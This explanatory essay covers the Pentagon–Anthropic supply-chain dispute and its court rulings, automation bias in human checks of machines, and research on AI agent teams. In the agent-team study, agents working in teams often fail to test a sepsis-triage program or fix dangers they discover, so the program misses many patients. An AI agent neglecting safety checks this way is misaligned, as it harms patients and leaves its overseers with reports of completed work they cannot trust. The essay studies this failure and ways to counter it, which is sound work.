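On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He accused the company and its chief executive of "arrogance and betrayal", but not Claude, whose capabilities he had praised three days earlier.

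The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the armed forces would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon without alleging sabotage, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

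Anthropic replied that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Every new version was a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

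On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no secret switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

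| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's influence | None over a model already installed | Training of each new version |
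| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation |

The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, but not necessarily about what counts as a supply-chain risk, since the laws define it differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is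 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The majority's reasoning fits an account of reliance that leaves out motives. A buyer can worry about what a supplier could do to a system without thinking badly of the supplier. But every company that trains new versions of a model can alter that model, so this ability alone does not explain why one supplier is a greater risk than another. The majority's explanation was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Another buyer could reduce the risk by requiring notice of changes, keeping the last version it had tested, and having a second supplier ready. These measures would not have ended the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because they disagreed about who should decide what Claude was for. Anthropic, in turn,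 had to trust the Pentagon to respect the two restrictions, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Staff who stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, when other evidence should have led to a different decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

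| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The results show that a hospital cannot count a radiologist who has seen the program's answer as an independent check on it. They cannot be used to estimate how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice, because the researchers chose the errors and made them far more common than a good program's would be.

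Making the program more accurate may not solve this problem, because errors would become rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A physician who checks 50 scans a day would meet an error about once every 20 working days if the program erred once in 1,000 scans, and about once every 160 if it erred once in 8,000.

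The share of scans with an error that gets past both the program and the physician is

p × (1 − d),

where p is the program's error rate and d is the chance that she catches an error. Suppose the program errs once in 1,000 scans and she catches 80 per cent of the errors. Two errors in 10,000 scans then get through. If a new version errs only once in 4,000 scans, but she becomes so used to correct readings that she catches only 20 per cent of the errors, two in 10,000 still get through. These figures are invented, but they show how an organisation could buy a program four times as reliable and be no safer.

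The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the officers had stopped checking a navigation system that had served them well. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours. The ship ended up about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost income came to about $7 million.

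The officers checked the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver that was guiding the autopilot, so the check could not reveal an error in the receiver. They did not compare its readings with those of a separate radio navigation system, which was working. When the second officer did not see an expected buoy, he told the captain that he had seen it, because the receiver showed the ship on course. The Board blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training, and the design of the equipment, which signalled the change with a few small letters on a display.

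Interpretability would have added little here, since engineers knew exactly how the receiver worked. The crew needed a second source of information and a reason to believe it. An organisation that requires a check therefore also has to find out whether the check catches anything, even if staff carry it out every time, as Bob does in Ferrario's hospital example. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. A hospital could measure d in the same way, by mixing scans with known errors into a physician's work.

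### Giving a machine responsibility for safety

Organisations often try to prevent such lapses by putting one person in charge of safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000.

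No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those and nobody else would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable ones.

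Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program on real data, or to try to fix a danger when they found one. Across the models, programs made by single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than programs made by teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, discovering and fixing problems. Another Claude model judged whether agents had done these things. It had access to the outcome of each run, which might have influenced its judgements. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring a quotation from the record for every positive judgement.

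Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, though the effect varied across models. It worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team, which raised the average gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. The evidence comes from one family of models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles.

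The experiment suggests that part of such a role can work without moral agency. The safety lead's instructions led it to test the whole program and allowed it to repair the program. It did not have to deserve blame or feel guilty about missed patients. But being responsible for a task does not always mean having to answer for its failure. Parents can make a six-year-old responsible for feeding the cat, and the cat may be better fed as a result, but the parents have to answer for it if the cat starves. Similarly, if the sepsis program were used on real patients and some of them died, the safety lead could not give their families a meaningful apology or compensation, so the hospital would need a person who could.

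A human safety officer may also have to withhold approval when her superiors want it. The agents in the sepsis task faced a conflict between safety and cost, but nobody pressed the safety lead to give way. Srinivasan and colleagues came closer to this in a third task, where teams wrote consulting proposals, some under instructions that put business first. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. However, another language model gave the scores, and an agent that resists a general instruction may still yield to a manager who argues with it. An organisation that wanted to rely on an agent in this role would have to test that too.

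### Autopilots and drugs

Organisations have long entrusted lives to things that have no morality, such as autopilots and drugs that nobody fully understands. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Durán and Pozzi describe the clinical trials, scientific debate and independent testing that a new drug goes through before regulators in the United States or the European Union approve it. If this is enough for a drug, why should a hospital ask for more from a program that reads scans?

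The comparison with lithium is a good argument that people can safely depend on a machine without it having good motives. But for drugs, institutions already provide most of what the test showed to be missing. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and its manufacturer can be sued. Patients can refuse it, and doctors report side effects after it goes on sale. The manufacturer also needs permission before making a major change to how it produces the drug. A hospital could not cite lithium to justify buying an AI system without similar arrangements.

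People also have different grounds for relying on drugs and autopilots. A trial can show that a drug works without showing how, by comparing thousands of patients who took it with others who did not. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take a century. Engineers instead analyse how each part could fail and add backups, so they need to understand the design. Both approaches are hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because it has no single use on which to run a trial and nobody can yet list the ways it might fail.

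High-stakes organisations also depend on people being honest with each other. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Engineers at Boeing knew what the software was designed to do, but the pilots of the first aircraft had not been told that it existed. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from regulators, airlines and pilots.
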